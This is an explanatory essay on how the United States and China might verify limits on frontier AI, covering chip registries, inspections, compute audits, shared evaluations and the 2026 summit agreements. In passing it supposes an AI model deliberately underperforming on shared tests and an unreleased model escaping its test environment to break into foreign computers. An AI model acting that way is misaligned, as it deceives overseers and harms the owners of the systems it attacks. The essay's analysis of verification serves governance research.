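The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963, when they were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Sensors outside a country could detect explosions in the air, but telling an underground test from an earthquake sometimes required an on-site inspection. The Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and the treaty they signed did not ban underground tests. The defence website War on the Rocks recommends that anyone designing limits on AI study these negotiations.

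Model weights would be the most dangerous AI secret to expose, because a copy works as well as the original. An inspector can't take a warhead away, but could carry a copy of a model's weights on a pocket-sized drive. At one byte per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of a model like Kimi K3 would fit on a 4-terabyte drive.

Training methods are harder to steal in bulk than model weights, but an inspector who has understood a new method can't forget it. A method is also more useful to whichever side has more chips. If a Chinese laboratory showed American inspectors a better training method, American companies could apply it to about five times as much computing power. China therefore has a particular reason to protect its methods, while the United States may worry more about its weights.

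Data centre locations look easier to share. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The largest AI sites are visible from space anyway. But sharing locations also shows a rival where to attack, which matters more if that rival has threatened to sabotage AI projects. Countries can't protect a data centre that draws 200 megawatts by putting it on a submarine, as they can with missiles.

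### Would higher stakes make states open up?

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a race to superintelligence could lead to war, loss of control, or the end of democratic government even in the country that won it. States should therefore prefer mutual restraint strongly enough to accept more exposure than they did in earlier arms races.

In the inequality, this means a larger B. But higher stakes also make successful cheating and the secrets more valuable. If G, B and S all triple while the punishment K stays at 20, inspections would have to catch both more and fewer than 75% of violations, so a deal that was possible before becomes impossible. If B rises sixfold while G and S triple, the state would accept complete exposure. Katzke and Futerman's argument works only if the benefit of restraint grows faster than the value of the secrets.

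Under their own payoffs, even crude inspections would be enough for an agreement. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it alone holds back, so it should hold back if it sees just an 11% chance that its rival will too. But their argument also assumes that states treat being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case. If holding back alone is bad enough, a state has to be almost certain that its rival will hold back too, as in the earlier example of the trust dilemma, and that requires very thorough inspections.

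Their conclusion depends on what leaders believe about the danger. If leaders think they would probably lose control of a superintelligence, they gain nothing by cheating, and inspections only have to reassure each side that the other understands this. If they expect to control it, they could gain by cheating, because the first to build it might dominate everyone else indefinitely. War on the Rocks warns that a race for such a lasting monopoly may lack the usual basis for arms control, because each side would rather win than accept a balance.

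Katzke and Futerman also claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, as in past cases where verification worked. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) treat these as two of the main factors in whether states can control a technology with both civilian and military uses. When inspectors can't easily tell the uses apart, they have to look more closely, and when the technology is used throughout the economy, closer inspection exposes more information.

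On present evidence, frontier AI does badly on both counts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a commercial product, on the same kind of chips that a secret military project would use, and companies run their most advanced research in data centres that also serve customers. A company could get most of the way to superintelligence while selling chatbots, though a government crash programme might be easier to recognise.

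### What each proposal would reveal

Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026. They discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and sort verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

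| Proposal | What the rival learns | What stays secret | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips there are, where they are and who owns them | What the chips are doing | Governments could adapt customs and sales records; tracking devices need more work |
| Site inspections | Whether the declared chips are really there | Code, data and weights, if the host can shield them | Ready to use |
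| Checks on how chips are used | The size and type of computing jobs | Code, data and weights, if the technology works as intended | Still in research |
| Shared evaluations | Scores on agreed tasks | Weights and training methods | Routine for released models; no US-China arrangement for unreleased ones |
| Outside evaluators inside laboratories | Potentially almost everything about capability and pace | Whatever the laboratory withholds or removes from the published report | METR has done it at Anthropic; no equivalent exists between rival states |

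The first three are mainly ways to check compliance with a limit. The last two could help show who is ahead, and rivals have made the fewest arrangements for them.

### Finding and visiting the chips

A registry would record each advanced chip when it left the factory, and inspectors would visit data centres to see whether the listed chips were there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) separates the questions of where an exported chip is, who is using it and what for. It rates on-site inspection as an established but invasive way to locate a chip. Video inspections would be less invasive once the cameras were in place.

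*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes physical inspections as deployable now, but they take a lot of labour and show only what was there on the day. Baker estimated that inspecting data centres would cost governments and companies about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less, if the rules covered only AI development that needs very large amounts of compute. Anthropic's small training runs make that condition harder to meet.

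Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. No country built a bomb in the facilities the system missed, because others discovered the programmes or the governments abandoned them first. But Iraq came close, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Inspectors now follow up tips from national intelligence agencies and can investigate suspect sites more easily.

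An AI registry would start with a gap of this kind, because nobody knows how many smuggled chips are already in China. As countries install more chips, this uncertainty will matter less for judging who has more computing power. It will still matter for enforcing a limit on training runs until the smuggled chips wear out, because a hidden run needs so few of them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to enforce limits on compute, but it covers only specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to later research. It assesses technical feasibility but not the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which may be larger than the technical ones. For example, a tool that American officials developed to stop chips from reaching China would be an awkward basis for a treaty with China, even if it worked well.

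### Checking jobs without reading them

Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know what the chips are doing. One approach uses hashes, which are short numbers that a computer calculates from files. Anyone who later receives a file can confirm that it matches its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A laboratory could record hashes of the data going into and out of its chips and hand over only those. Inspectors would then pick a few jobs at random, rerun them and check whether the results matched.

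The reruns would need a building that both countries trusted. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, describes a scheme that installs verification hardware in data centres and uses a jointly verified data centre to process confidential material without revealing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect the raw evidence when neither side trusts the other's processors. Other methods would still be needed to check from this evidence that the declared work was correct and within the rules.

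Random checks could be much more powerful here than in missile inspections, because rerunning a small piece of a job is cheaper than visiting a silo. If a laboratory had lied about 1% of its jobs, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of exposing at least one lie. But the checks can cover only jobs that passed through the recording equipment.

Supporters disagree about how soon this could work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors identifying the jobs that use the most compute and checking whether those jobs are research into more capable AI. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the government build a fully verifiable data centre, fund research on verification and develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help. IFP would have little reason to recommend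 this work if the tools already existed. Human inspectors could start quickly, but the technology that would let them check a rival's jobs without seeing its secrets isn't ready.

### An audit of computing time

The most detailed recent plan, which Larsen and Dean proposed on 17 November 2026, was designed for companies rather than rival states. AI companies would publish how they use their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

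Each company would log every job, recording its chip-hours, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. The company would convert hours on different chips to a common unit. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, such as serving customers. Research that improves both safety and capability would count as capability research. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research and that many cases are borderline. The published report would include an estimate of its own error and descriptions of, for example, 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as harmless.

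Larsen and Dean think this basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to misreport. They estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure, though this figure doesn't come from a trial.

They also suggest capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. That would be a large violation, but 21% is still far below the 64% in their example of a company that isn't slowing down. The audit could therefore confirm that a company had slowed down a lot, but it would be much worse at ruling out a particular training run. At a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, nearly twice as many as a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP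 would need.

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research would need such audits, including those that don't mention compute. For instance, a rule that companies must wait before using a new model internally would do little if they could use the model on chips that nobody monitors.

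Rival countries would find it hard to agree on an auditor. The public would see only percentages, but the auditor would need access to logs that point to a laboratory's code and datasets. China wouldn't trust an American firm to certify OpenAI, and the United States wouldn't let a Chinese firm read those logs. Larsen and Dean also want companies to make their disclosures in documents that carry legal penalties for lying, such as financial filings, but no court could impose a similar penalty on a government.

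Even a perfect audit wouldn't show who was ahead. A company that uses 20% of its five million chips for research is putting more compute into it than one that uses 60% of its one million, but the percentages alone would suggest the opposite.

### Sharing tests and testers

Rival governments could compare capability by giving their best models the same tasks. They would have to agree on the tasks, the supporting software and the amount of compute per attempt, since each affects the score. Each side could write half the questions and exchange digital fingerprints of them beforehand, so that neither could change its half later. A jointly verified data centre could run the tests without letting either side copy the other's model.

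Rivals might even be able to learn who was ahead without learning by how much. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires can find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Two laboratories could use the same kind of calculation to compare scores. But the calculation can't ensure that a laboratory enters its best model, or that the model doesn't deliberately do badly.

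More modest proposals concern the tests themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China should share some methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. Each country would then test its own models without revealing the scores, but the shared methods could help them agree on which results are dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) favours research on verification methods and shared protocols because it carries less risk of passing on dangerous capabilities or sensitive information.

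Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory can learn the most about its standing. METR's staff saw internal evidence at Anthropic that no benchmark could supply, but Anthropic removed most of the key parts before publication. An international version would probably need inspectors from neutral countries, as in nuclear inspections, and it would need more than interviews and documents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits. A suspicious rival would want the top level, which includes short-notice visits, tests on samples of the hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, but the scale's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

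### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the talks as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement by July.

That month, former American officials argued that the talks would serve national security by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The argument was probably a good way to persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it says.

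During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed on a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government wrote of AI.

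Neither arrangement provides for measurement. The announcements don't mention inspections, lists of chips, shared tests or outside evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that either country should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

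A warning could unintentionally reveal what a country's AI can do. If a Chinese official reported that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and broken into foreign computers, American analysts would learn that China had a model able to do that. Officials might delay the warning or keep it vague to avoid revealing this.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention measurement or inspection. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but didn't go into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

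The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement would be very hard to verify. Detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles, according to the Oxford study, and a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't.

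The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which didn't count any missiles either. SALT I followed in 1972 and relied on satellites for verification, and the superpowers did not let each other inspect their missile bases until 1987. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried. A dialogue and a hotline are not yet such a system, because neither gives anyone the authority to check chips.
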